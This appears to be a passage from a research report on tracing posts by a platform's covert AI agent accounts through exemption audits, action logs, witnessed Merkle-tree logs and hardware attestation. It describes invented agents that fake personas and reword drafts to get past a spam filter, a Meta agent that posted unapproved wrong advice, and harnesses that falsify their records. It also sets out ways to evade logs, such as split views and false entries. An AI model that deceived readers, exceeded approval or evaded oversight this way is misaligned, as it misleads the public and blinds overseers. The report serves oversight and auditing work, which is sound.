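Most of the reasons for exempting an account are reasons not to suspend it automatically, and they don't justify leaving it unmonitored. The integrity system can score exempt accounts like any others, record the results and send the suspicious ones to a person for review, without limiting or removing anything. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of staff time, and the help account stays online.

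The Oversight Board similarly recommended regular audits of the enforcement actions that technical corrections block. It thought Meta should be able to audit about 1,000 a day. At three minutes each, that would take 50 hours of work, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts.

Scoring works better on a short list of exempt accounts than on a whole platform, because hidden accounts are more common on the list. Suppose a company has 5,000 exempt accounts, including the 200 agents in the invented gardening groups. A detector that catches 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 160 agents and 48 others, a precision of 77%. The same detector had a precision of 4% when it was used to find 500 accounts among a million.

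However, a 1% false positive rate is probably much too optimistic, since many of these accounts are exempt because they set off the detectors. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of them, it would flag 1,440 innocent accounts along with the 160 agents, and precision would fall to 10%. Staff could still check 1,600 accounts, but they would soon tire of doing it every week. Comparing each account's behaviour with the stated reason for its exemption would help. A help account that sends 10,000 identical replies fits that reason. If it starts posting personal stories about gardening, it no longer does, even if it posts less than before.

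The scores should also stay out of the training data until somebody has checked them. Otherwise the company would keep labelling its own accounts benign merely because it has not acted against them.

This remedy has two weaknesses. First, software that calls internal libraries directly may bypass the point where the detector gets its data, so the company would need to run the detector later, where the platform stores every post regardless of how it arrived. Second, a manager who ordered a hidden network could ignore the alerts. Scoring is therefore most useful against agents that have started deceiving people without being told to, since the company would probably want to know about them.

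### A register that auditors can check

Someone outside the chain of command has to be able to see the exemptions if a company prefers not to know what its own systems are doing. A register would list each exempt account or service, the rule it is exempt from, the reason, who requested and approved the exemption, who is responsible for it now and when it ends. It should group entries by account so that an auditor can see when several narrow exemptions add up to a broad one. It should also show how many enforcement actions each exemption has blocked, so that the auditor can question an increase from two last month to 900 this month.

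An auditor can't assume that the register is complete, because an exemption may be a line of code that nobody entered. To test it, the auditor can take a random sample of cases in which a detector recommended action but none was taken, then look for the register entry that explains each one. If 300 sampled cases all have a valid entry, the true share without one is probably below 1%. A company could still hide a small number of exemptions, but each sample would risk exposing them. The auditor can also send harmless test posts through internal services and see which checks they skip.

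Meta objected to showing the Oversight Board its list because the list would identify users. That objection is much weaker for platform-run accounts, which have no private person behind them. A better argument against publishing the whole register is that hackers could use a list of trusted accounts and services to choose targets, as the abuse of the support assistant suggests. The company could publish totals by type and show the details only to auditors, though ensuring the auditors' independence is a separate problem.

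Even a thorough audit of this kind works only if a detector has flagged something. If a platform's software posts through a route that no detector covers, the auditor has no blocked actions to sample and would need a record of the posts and of the software that made them.

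## What must be recorded to trace a post to an internal system?

A platform needs an action log to trace a post to its own software. The log records what an automated system did, when, under which instruction and with what result. One reliable entry, recorded at the point where the platform stores posts, is enough to establish that the company's software published a post. Explaining why it did so requires a much fuller record, because the cause may be an instruction written months earlier, a request from another agent or something the software had just read.

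### One post through the write path

Take the invented agent that told a gardening group about a gutter that leaked in the night. Before members see the story, it passes through a chain of software called the write path:

1. A scheduler detects that nobody has posted in the group for two days and starts the agent.
2. The agent's program builds a prompt from its standing instruction, the group's recent posts and the shared memory of what has worked in other groups.
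3. The model drafts a story. The spam filter blocks it for being too much like another agent's, so the model rewords it, and the new draft passes.
4. The program makes a tool call, a structured request to other software, which asks the posting service to publish the text.
5. The posting service checks that the caller may use this account, gives the post an identifier and stores it.

| Field | Entry for the gutter story | What it helps to establish |
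|---|---|---|
| Account and agent | "Margaret H.", run by agent 117 | Who operated the account |
| System and model version | Group-revival service, release 42, and the exact model | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Standing instruction | "Raise the number of members who post each week", version 3, with its author | Whether anyone ordered a false persona |
| Triggering event | No posts for 48 hours | Why the agent posted then |
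| Inputs | Eight recent posts and two items from shared memory | Where the idea came from |
| Tool call and result | The full text, accepted by the posting service | What the agent tried to do |
| Checks and approval | One draft blocked, one passed; human approval not required | Whether a person saw it first |
| Disclosure | The profile and label that members saw that day | What readers could know |
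| Post identifier and time | The number and time that the posting service assigned | Which stored post this entry explains |

The posting service should store the caller's identity with every post, including those by ordinary members. It should take that identity from the caller's login credential, because software could enter anything in a field it fills in itself. Engineers can then compare the posting service's records with the agents' own log. If the service counts 8,000 posts from the agents in a week and the log contains 7,940, engineers need to explain the 60-post difference.

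A log can list every action and still be of little use if it leaves out the details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry which shows that an agent called a database but omits what it asked for and what it received. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the software complied. For example, if a platform forbids its agents to post without a person's approval but the log has no approval field, no number of entries can show whether the agents broke the rule. A blank field is hardly better, because it could mean either that nobody approved the post or that the software failed to record the approval. The entry should therefore say "not required" or "refused" when that is the case.

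The log should also include blocked drafts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats the sequence of actions, rather than any single action, as the unit of harm. Investigators with only the published posts would see only that the agents write in varied styles. If they also had the blocked drafts, they would see that the agents reworded their stories until the stories passed the spam filter, which is close to the "adversarial methods" in Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

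Recording why an agent acted is harder than recording what it did. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes an audit trail that covers both, but its sample code stores little more than the time, session, function name and any error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also keep reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. These traces are useful, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced the post.

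An investigator can test whether an input caused a post by rerunning the model with and without it. If 40 of 50 reruns produce a first-person story when the shared memory is in the prompt, and only 3 of 50 do so without it, the memory is the likely cause. This works only if the company has kept the inputs and the version of the model that wrote the post.

### Two incidents at Meta

A case involving Muse, Meta's personal agent, shows the value of recording inputs. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites an internal post by an employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tide information. One day Muse also included the balances of two bank accounts. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sharing someone else's details. But Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it may have made up the balances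 too. A log of inputs should settle this by showing whether Muse had retrieved another customer's data just before it wrote the message.

Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A plausible explanation emerged only because a curious colleague discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

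The other incident, in March 2026, involved an agent that Meta's own staff used. The Information reconstructed it from internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed that it happened. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

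Meta's records seem to have worked fairly well here, since the company could quickly connect the exposure to one forum reply, the agent that wrote it and the engineer who had started the agent. The company also had two clues that it would not get from a hidden network of accounts. A footer identified the reply as automated, and the engineer knew that nobody had asked for permission to post it.

An action log should record posts as actions, because posting is nearly all that a network of fake accounts does. Meta's agent posted a response without approval, and the company's spokesperson said it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The log should also show whether the agent's software ever requested approval. According to *Right to History* (2026), LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent but leaves no verifiable history of the pause.

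### When one agent instructs another

The gutter story might involve several agents. A planning agent chooses the groups, a writing agent drafts the posts and a posting agent publishes them. If the log names only the posting agent, it omits the two that decided what to post and where.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple format for preserving such a chain. Each task has its own identifier, the identifier of the task that called it (its "parent"), and a workflow identifier shared by all tasks in the same job. An investigator can start with the posting task and follow the parent identifiers back to the writing task, the planning task and then the manager's goal. If the writing agent's entry is missing, the chain breaks, but the workflow identifier still shows that the planning and posting agents were working on the same job.

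*SARC* (2026) adds who chose the action, who carried it out and what authority they had. No agent in the chain should have a permission that anyone before it lacked. If the planning agent may post in only 20 groups, it can't authorise the posting agent to post in a twenty-first. *SARC* also warns against summaries such as "the agent decided", which hide whether the agent made the choice or followed another agent's instruction.

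When an agent works through a member's account, the platform often logs its requests exactly as if the member had made them, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. The paper proposes a credential that names both the member and the agent. If Ana asks an agent called Muse to invite friends to a barbecue, the "sub" field names Ana, whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" field names Muse.

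Even that would not be enough if the platform were the suspect. Suppose the company told Muse to write to Ana's friends because they had stopped opening the app. The credential could still name Ana and Muse, although Ana had asked for nothing. The log therefore needs separate entries for who started the task and whose account the agent used.

The standards for agent identity are unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is considering a proposal called Web Bot Auth, under which agents would sign their requests to websites. That would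 help a platform recognise other companies' agents, but the platform's own agents can post internally without making a web request.

A platform can identify its own agents without waiting for these standards. The hard cases in South's paper mostly involve agents that cross between organisations, whereas a platform controls the agent, the account database and the posting service. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever runs the software that coordinates a group of agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent. For platform-run accounts, that is normally the company.

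### Where the trail breaks

| Route | What the posting service records | What might restore the link |
|---|---|---|
| Several systems share one service account | A general name such as "content-service" | A separate credential for each agent |
| Staff paste a model's text into an ordinary account | A person typing on a phone | A search for the same text in the model's saved outputs |
| Staff use the programming interface meant for outside developers | An outside developer's app | The app's registration details and network addresses |
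| A contractor runs the accounts | Ordinary members | Invoices, and a contract that gives the company the contractor's logs |
| An agent operates a web browser | Clicks and typing, much like a member's | Logs from the computer that ran the browser |

All these routes except the shared service account can make the company's activity look like an outsider's. A search for posts by internal systems would then find nothing, even though every entry in the posting service's log was accurate. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish a browser agent's actions from the user's.

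The text of a post may also contain some evidence of its source. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds faint statistical signals to a model's word choices, which someone with the key can later use to identify the agent that wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its agent-level score was only 22% to 24%, though the alternatives scored no more than about 4%. The company would also have to add the signals in advance, so the method wouldn't work for a model that a contractor brings in from elsewhere.

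Twitter may have lacked much more basic records. Peiter Zatko, its head of security from November 2020 until it dismissed him in January 2022, later became a whistleblower. His *Questions for the Record* (2022), a set of written answers to US senators, describes several occasions when he needed to know who had accessed or created certain data and learned that there was no way to find out. Many engineers had also told him that anyone with basic engineering access could work out how to post as any user.

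Zatko testified that thousands of attempts to access internal systems failed every week without anyone noticing (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2022). Twitter had to set up a small team and a special environment to monitor one suspected foreign agent on its staff. Logging that starts only when someone is under suspicion can't show what that person did before.

A second former employee complained about an internal function called "GodMode". Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter originally built it so that staff could tweet for advertisers who couldn't do so themselves, and that it let engineers post from any account. As many as 4,000 employees could use it, and Twitter could not log which engineers did, according to the complaint quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog.

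CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022) reports that Twitter called Zatko's account a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies. According to KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks*, the company said that staff needed a business reason to access the live service and could change it only with code that had met record-keeping and review requirements. However, a record of code changes would not show which engineer had used an existing tool to post from someone else's account.

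In his original disclosure, Zatko said there was "no logging" of what engineers did on the live service. That was probably too strong, since the written answers refer to "insufficient logging" and allow for exceptions, but the two whistleblowers broadly agree. In 2020, teenagers who had broken into Twitter's internal systems tweeted from prominent accounts. None of this is evidence that Twitter ran covert accounts, but if it had, its own investigators might have been unable to trace the posts.

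### Grouping posts by instruction

With a good log, an investigator can search for coordination directly instead of inferring it from similar wording or timing. The query selects every post by an internal system, groups the posts by standing instruction and counts the accounts in each group. The investigator then compares what those accounts told readers about themselves. For the invented platform, one week might look like this:

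| Standing instruction | Accounts | Posts | Accounts that disclosed the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about lost passwords | 3 | 41,000 | 3 |
| Check that comments arrive | 5 | 50,400 | 0, but only staff can see them |
| Raise the number of members who post each week | 200 | 8,000 | 12 |

The gardening agents post the least, but 188 of them followed a single instruction and hid their operator from real members. The investigator would next look for threads where several of them appear, and check the posts for invented homes, jobs and household problems such as leaking gutters. The record must show each profile as readers saw it at the time, because an account can drop its label later, as several of the US military's accounts did on Twitter.

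Matching prompts exactly is too strict, because each agent may have its own. If one begins "You are Margaret, a retired teacher" and another "You are Tom, who restores motorcycles", the query returns 200 groups with one member each. The investigator should therefore also group posts by the template that produced the prompts, the workflow that started the agents and the memory they share. Matching on any shared sentence would be too loose, since a company may put the same paragraph about politeness in every prompt it uses.

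If no version of the instruction mentions personas, the investigator can look for their origin by plotting the weekly share of first-person stories and checking what entered the shared memory just before that share rose. The company should also record when staff opened reports about the agents. The evidence would then show that a manager saw the invented neighbours in week six and left the agents running.

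### Privacy, cost and how long to keep it

Privacy is the strongest reason to limit such a log. An agent that reads members' messages before it replies will fill its log with those messages, and Muse may handle bank balances and reminders about private conversations. South notes that the traceability needed for an audit can also produce detailed profiles of what people do. Copying data into a log also makes it harder to delete. Zatko said that Twitter couldn't reliably delete a user's data because it didn't know where all of it was.

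For most inputs, the log can store a pointer to the original message and a digital fingerprint of its text. An investigator with permission can then open the original and check that it hasn't changed. If the member deletes the message, the log doesn't keep a readable copy, but the investigator may no longer be able to rerun the model. Privacy is much less of a concern for the instructions, tool calls and public posts of platform-run accounts, which contain few private details about members.

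Added delay and storage are less convincing objections. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. For the gardening agents, 8,000 posts a week at a generous 20 kilobytes each would need only about 8 gigabytes of storage a year. If ten million people each had an agent that took 20 actions a day, the same log would need about 1.5 petabytes a year. That is a lot, but far less than the 300 petabytes Twitter reportedly moved to Google's cloud in 2018 for analysis alone.

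The company could keep the bulky inputs for a year and the short entries, with their identifiers, versions and approvals, for at least as long as the posts stay online. It should keep every version of a standing instruction, because one page of text may explain thousands of posts. Deleting everything after 30 days would be much too soon even for the gardening agents, because the log of their first stories would be gone before the analyst noticed the agents in week six. Twitter suspended many of the military's accounts almost five years after exempting them, so an investigator who wanted to know how the exemption began would have needed records almost five years old.

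## How can the record be protected from the company that keeps it?

Even a complete action log is poor evidence if the company can edit it undetected. A manager alarmed by the analyst's report in week six could delete the gardening agents' entries, or add a line to an old standing instruction telling them never to invent a persona. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such changes without trusting the company, though it doesn't prevent them. The technique is mature. Browsers rely on it for website certificates, and Meta uses it for encryption keys in WhatsApp and Messenger. It works well against a company that alters its records later, but much less well against one that omitted or falsified entries from the start.

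### From a hash to a tree

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash whether the text is one word or a year of posts. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Someone who has kept the hash of a log entry can therefore check later whether the entry has changed.

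In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. If the company deletes entry 40 of the gardening agents' 8,000 weekly entries, all the later hashes change. But the company can recompute them in under a second, so an outsider can detect the deletion only if they already have one of the original later hashes.

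A secret key doesn't protect a record from the company that holds the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes an agent log whose keyed hash chain detected all 500 attempts at tampering, including deleted, reordered and forged entries. However, the attacker in these trials didn't have the key, and a platform would have the key to its own log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the log's keeper can't be trusted. The keeper signs a new summary of the whole log whenever it adds an entry, and outside auditors collect these summaries and demand proof that they agree with one another. With a hash chain, an auditor has to go through every entry between two summaries. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with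 the tree that Crosby and Wallach designed.

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                abcdefgh
            /              \
        abcd                efgh
       /    \              /    \
     ab      cd          ef      gh
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
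   a    b  c    d      e    f  g    h
```

Here *a* is the hash of the first entry, *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* joined together, and the root, *abcdefgh*, depends on all eight entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rule, where ‖ means "joined to":

- hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

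The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose the gutter story is the fourth entry and an auditor has the root. To prove that the story is in the log, the company supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: *c*, *ab* and *efgh*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* to get *cd*, combines *ab* and *cd* to get *abcd*, and combines that with *efgh*. If the result is the root, the story is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion entries (slightly fewer than 2³⁰) needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

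A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of *abcd* and *ef*. The company later presents the root for eight entries and supplies *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The auditor checks that *abcd* and *ef* still give the old root. The auditor then combines *ef* with *gh*, and *abcd* with the result, which should give the new root. If the company had deleted the gutter story, *abcd* would have changed, and the company could not find hashes that produced both roots. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

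### Fixing a text without showing it

The company can publish a root without revealing the entries. But outsiders who receive the hash of a single entry can guess the entry if it is short or predictable. If the entry only records whether a person approved a post, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which hash matches. The company should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep the number secret. The resulting hash is a commitment, which hides the entry but prevents the company from swapping it for another later.

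Say the company published a commitment to the agents' standing instruction in March. In September, an investigator asks for the instruction and its random number, hashes them together and compares the result with the March value. If the company had since added a line forbidding invented personas, the values would not match. If the company can't produce the original, the investigator still knows that something is missing and roughly when the company wrote it.

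Commitments also reduce the conflict with privacy. When a member deletes a post, the company can erase the text and the random number and keep only the hash, which reveals nothing useful by itself. Crosby and Wallach also describe how a keeper can remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else.

### Two logs from one company

Consistency proofs don't prevent a split-view attack, in which the company keeps two logs and shows them to different people. A platform could give its members' apps a log that includes the gutter story and give an investigator one that doesn't. Both logs only ever grow, so both pass every inclusion and consistency proof, and the fraud can be detected only by comparing the two roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around their checks this way, but their standard doesn't specify a remedy.

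Auditors can compare the roots they receive, but this only works if those who received conflicting roots are in contact. A more reliable solution is to use witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last root they signed for a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. An honest witness won't sign both versions of a split log, because neither is an extension of the other. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets software that uses the log require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before it trusts an inclusion proof.

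The quorum has to be large enough that the company cannot get two conflicting versions of the log signed. Suppose there are seven witnesses and two will sign anything the company gives them. If the quorum is four, the company can show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to another two, then add both dishonest signatures to each. If the quorum is five, each version needs three honest signatures, which would take six honest witnesses when there are only five. A quorum of six would be too high, because the two dishonest witnesses could block the log by refusing to sign.

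Witnesses have little work to do, since they check a few hashes and don't need to read any posts. But this means they can't tell whether an entry is true.

### Certificates and WhatsApp keys

Certificate Transparency is the largest working example. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certification authority. A careless or compromised authority could give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website. Authorities therefore send the certificates they issue to public logs and get signed timestamps in return. Browsers can refuse a certificate without these timestamps, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

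Version 2.0, the standard quoted above, formally replaced the original from 2013, but it has the status "Experimental" and isn't what browsers mainly use. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* accepts logs that follow either the original version or a newer design, the Static CT API. Let's Encrypt, a certification authority that also runs logs, scheduled its logs of the original type to shut down on 28 February 2026. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the cloud costs of these logs were approaching seven figures a year. By then, Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. The newer logs store the same kind of Merkle tree as plain files, which are much cheaper to serve.

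The old design also had a weakness that would matter for posts. A log could return its signed timestamp immediately and add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours, a deadline that several important logs missed. Static logs add the certificate before returning the timestamp. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), goes further by making the log entry part of the certificate. The authority logs what it is certifying, outside cosigners check the log, and the certificate consists of the certified information, an inclusion proof and the signatures. Some cosigners also keep a full copy of the log, which is useful because outsiders can use a tamper-evident log to detect that its keeper destroyed records, but not to recover them.

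Browser makers have also ended an exemption for test certificates, similar to the exemptions that platforms give their own test accounts. DigiCert, another certification authority, announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, because Chrome's rules required it.

WhatsApp shows that a platform company can let outsiders check its log. To send an encrypted message, Joe's phone gets Alice's public key from WhatsApp. If WhatsApp or an intruder in its systems supplies a different key, Joe may encrypt the message for an eavesdropper. WhatsApp therefore keeps its users' keys in a tree-shaped directory and publishes a new root for each batch of changes (an epoch).

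Since 2024 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has audited the directory. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe two separate checks:

1. Cloudflare checks that each epoch follows the last one and that WhatsApp hasn't submitted another version of it. Cloudflare then adds a timestamp and signs the epoch.
2. A slower program recomputes the change from the old tree to the new one, to confirm that WhatsApp only made permitted additions.

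Cloudflare sees hashes, not phone numbers or keys, and anyone can download the proofs and repeat the checks. Meta extended the system to Messenger in November 2025 (Meta, *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger*, 2025), and Cloudflare's public dashboard now covers both apps. One outside auditor is much better than none, but users who rely only on its signature would not be protected if it colluded with Meta.

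The directory is much easier to check because it contains keys rather than posts. Alice's own phone created her key, so her app can detect a false one.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Crosby and Wallach assumed that people were honest when they submitted events, and that only the log's keeper might cheat. On a platform, the company runs both the agents and the log, so it could publish a story without logging it, and every proof about the remaining entries would still be valid.

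Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can show that a log is complete. Applied to posts, the argument considers a log of two posts, both approved by a person. These may be the agent's only posts, or the agent may have published a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and the roots that witnesses countersigned are identical in both cases. A test that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both, so it can never safely confirm that a person approved every post. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one confirmed post that is missing from a complete record of approvals.

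The same problem arises with coding agents, because the software that runs the agent usually also writes the record of what it did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one such program and then made the program falsify its records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not written. All 28 records passed the hash chain's integrity check.

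Careful reading didn't help much either. When the researchers made one small change to each of 115 records, human readers identified 37% of the altered copies by majority vote. The best AI reader identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another reader identified 85% but also wrongly suspected 42% of the originals.

Keeping a second record worked. Separate software logged all traffic between the agent program and the model, as well as the processes the program started and the files it changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program that nobody had tampered with, had left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, so an incomplete log is not always a sign of fraud.

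Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the second record is honest. To test the record, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched. A platform that runs its own model has no outside provider to check against. It could have one team keep the agents' log and another keep the posting service's log, as in the comparison of 7,940 and 8,000 posts. Comparing the logs should catch bugs and might catch a rogue team, but the same executives control both teams. Outside the company, only the readers of a hidden network's posts are sure to see them.

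### No log entry, no display

Those readers could provide the second record if the platform adopted a rule like the one for certificates, so that members' apps displayed only posts that were in the log:

1. The posting service enters a commitment to the text, account, time and origin of each post.
2. The log adds the entry to its tree, and witnesses countersign the new root.
3. The platform sends the post to members' apps with an inclusion proof.
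4. Each app checks the proof and the witnesses' signatures, and displays the post only if both are valid.

The rule requiring an entry has to cover everyone's posts. If it covered only posts by internal systems, the company could skip the entry for the gutter story, which would then look like a member's post that never needed one.

The amount of data seems manageable. A member who scrolls past 300 posts would download about 288 kilobytes of proofs, and the hashes for a billion posts would take up roughly 64 gigabytes. Delay is a bigger problem. Chrome allows the newer certificate logs at most a minute to add a certificate, which would be fine for a gardening post but not for a chat message. For messages, the app could accept a signed promise to add the entry and check for it later, but it would then detect a broken promise only after the member had read the message.

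The more serious weakness is the app. Browsers usually check certificates issued by other organisations, but a social network writes its own app and could program it to skip the check for certain posts. Outsiders would need to inspect the app's code or repeat the check themselves. Since 2022, a browser extension has let users of WhatsApp's web version confirm that they receive the same code as everyone else, by comparing its hash with one held by Cloudflare. But someone would still have to read that code to find a hidden exception.

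Repeating the check on a random sample of displayed posts is simpler. If a share *p* of displayed posts have no entry, the probability that a sample of *n* includes at least one such post is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of displayed posts have no entry, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A hidden network might be much rarer. If members saw ten million different posts a week and the 8,000 by gardening agents had no entries, only 0.08% of posts would be missing from the record. A random sample of 300 posts would have a 21% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would require about 3,700 posts. This is still practical because software can do the checking. Investigators can also look where agents are most likely to be. If agents wrote half the posts in the quiet groups, five posts chosen at random from those groups would have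 about a 97% chance of including at least one by an agent.

The company must not choose the sample, since it could leave out posts that have no entries in the record. Posts collected from volunteers' screens would be better, but volunteers may rarely visit quiet gardening groups, so investigators would have to recruit members there or join the groups themselves. They should also check from ordinary accounts, because the company could otherwise include entries only for posts it shows to known investigators.

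### A member who never existed

The company could pass all of these checks by writing a false entry. Suppose it logs the gutter story as a post by an ordinary member, Margaret H. The proof would still be valid, the witnesses would still sign the root, and a sample of any size would still find an entry for every post.

With certificates, someone outside the log has a reason to notice a false entry. A bank, for example, knows which certificates it ordered. A real member could likewise look up their own posts and find one they didn't write. That would help expose the use of a tool like Twitter's "GodMode", which reportedly let engineers post from anyone's account. *Updates in Witness Ecosystem*, a 2024 presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, assigns the job of looking for false entries to a "monitor" and the job of checking how the log is built to an auditor. Monitoring won't expose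 Margaret's posts, because she doesn't exist and no real member can report that they didn't write them.

The log is still useful against this kind of lie because the company can't change its entries later. If the company falsely labels 8,000 posts a week as members' posts, those labels will still be there when an inquiry begins. An investigator can then check a sample of those entries for missing logins or logins from the company's own servers.

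The earlier sampling calculation assumed that the investigator would recognise every bad case. Missing entries are obvious, but the investigator may not recognise every false one. If 1% of entries have a false origin and the investigator can recognise 80% of those, a sample of 300 has a 91% chance of exposing at least one. If the company has invented plausible logins and the investigator can recognise only 20%, the chance falls to 45%. A larger sample would help unless the forgeries are impossible to recognise.

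### What hardware can add

Some computer chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program they are running. The chip hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can compare the hash with that of a published program. If a posting service ran on such a chip, outsiders could check that its code publishes a post only if the post has a log entry.

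Protected hardware can also help prevent split views. *Right to History* mentions an earlier system that gave each machine a small protected memory to which software could add records but not change them. Machines could then no longer send each other conflicting histories without being detected, and a group could tolerate faults in up to half its machines, rather than the usual third. A transparency.dev post on hardening witnesses (2025) suggests using protected hardware for witnesses too.

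Meta already combines hardware and public logging for encrypted backups. Help Net Security's *Meta adds proof-based security to encrypted backups* reports that Meta will publish evidence of how it deploys each new group of security modules. Users can run an open-source tool to check the related files against a log and Cloudflare's auditor.

Attestation has two limits. First, the company keeps the machines in its own buildings, and Crosby and Wallach point out that hardware schemes depend on resisting an attacker with complete physical access. Second, even a perfect chip can only attest to the program it runs. If an agent logs in as Margaret, the approved posting service will record a post by Margaret. If the company sends posts through a second service without such a chip, the approved service won't record them at all. An app that accepted only posts signed by the approved service would block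 posts from the second service, but not posts the agent makes as Margaret.

### From proposals to practice

Several proposals from 2026 would apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* records agents' actions at the operating-system level in a Merkle tree like those used in Certificate Transparency. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event, lets the owner disclose events one at a time, and anchors the log in a public blockchain to make it hard to backdate. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because it can protect only the events that reach it.

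According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident audit records for agents, but its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient. Zhao recommends that every deployment name a second writer to record each kind of important action and routinely compare the two records.

Current agent software is far behind these proposals. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. Thirteen had nothing comparable, and the other three just wrote append-only logs of their own activity.

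No large social network has announced a witnessed log of all its posts, or an app that refuses to display posts missing from such a log. Bluesky comes closest in one respect, because its protocol stores each account's posts in a signed Merkle tree, but the company that hosts the account usually holds the signing key, and no witnesses countersign a complete history. Meta has more relevant experience, since it already runs directories with outside auditors for two of the world's largest messaging apps. A log of posts would have to handle many more entries, but the technology is probably not the main obstacle.

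## Can labels, watermarks and signatures tell the public where a post came from?

Whether AI made a post, which account published it, and who controls that account are separate questions, though people often merge them. A retired teacher may post a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, and a company's employee may type a post by hand under an invented name. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends on who controls the accounts, but most tools companies have built address only whether AI made the content.

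### Labels on accounts and posts

Readers could learn from the label "AI managed by Meta" on the company's 2023 characters that a character was artificial and that Meta ran the account. Meta (2023) also announced at the launch that it managed the profiles. Such a label is believable because a company has little reason to claim falsely that it runs a chatbot. A missing label is much weaker evidence that an account is independent, since the company decides which of its accounts to label.

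Meta's more common label, "AI info", concerns content. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company adds it to images, video and audio when it detects standard AI markers or the uploader discloses the use of AI. If AI only modified the content, readers have to open a menu to find out, according to a Meta help page.

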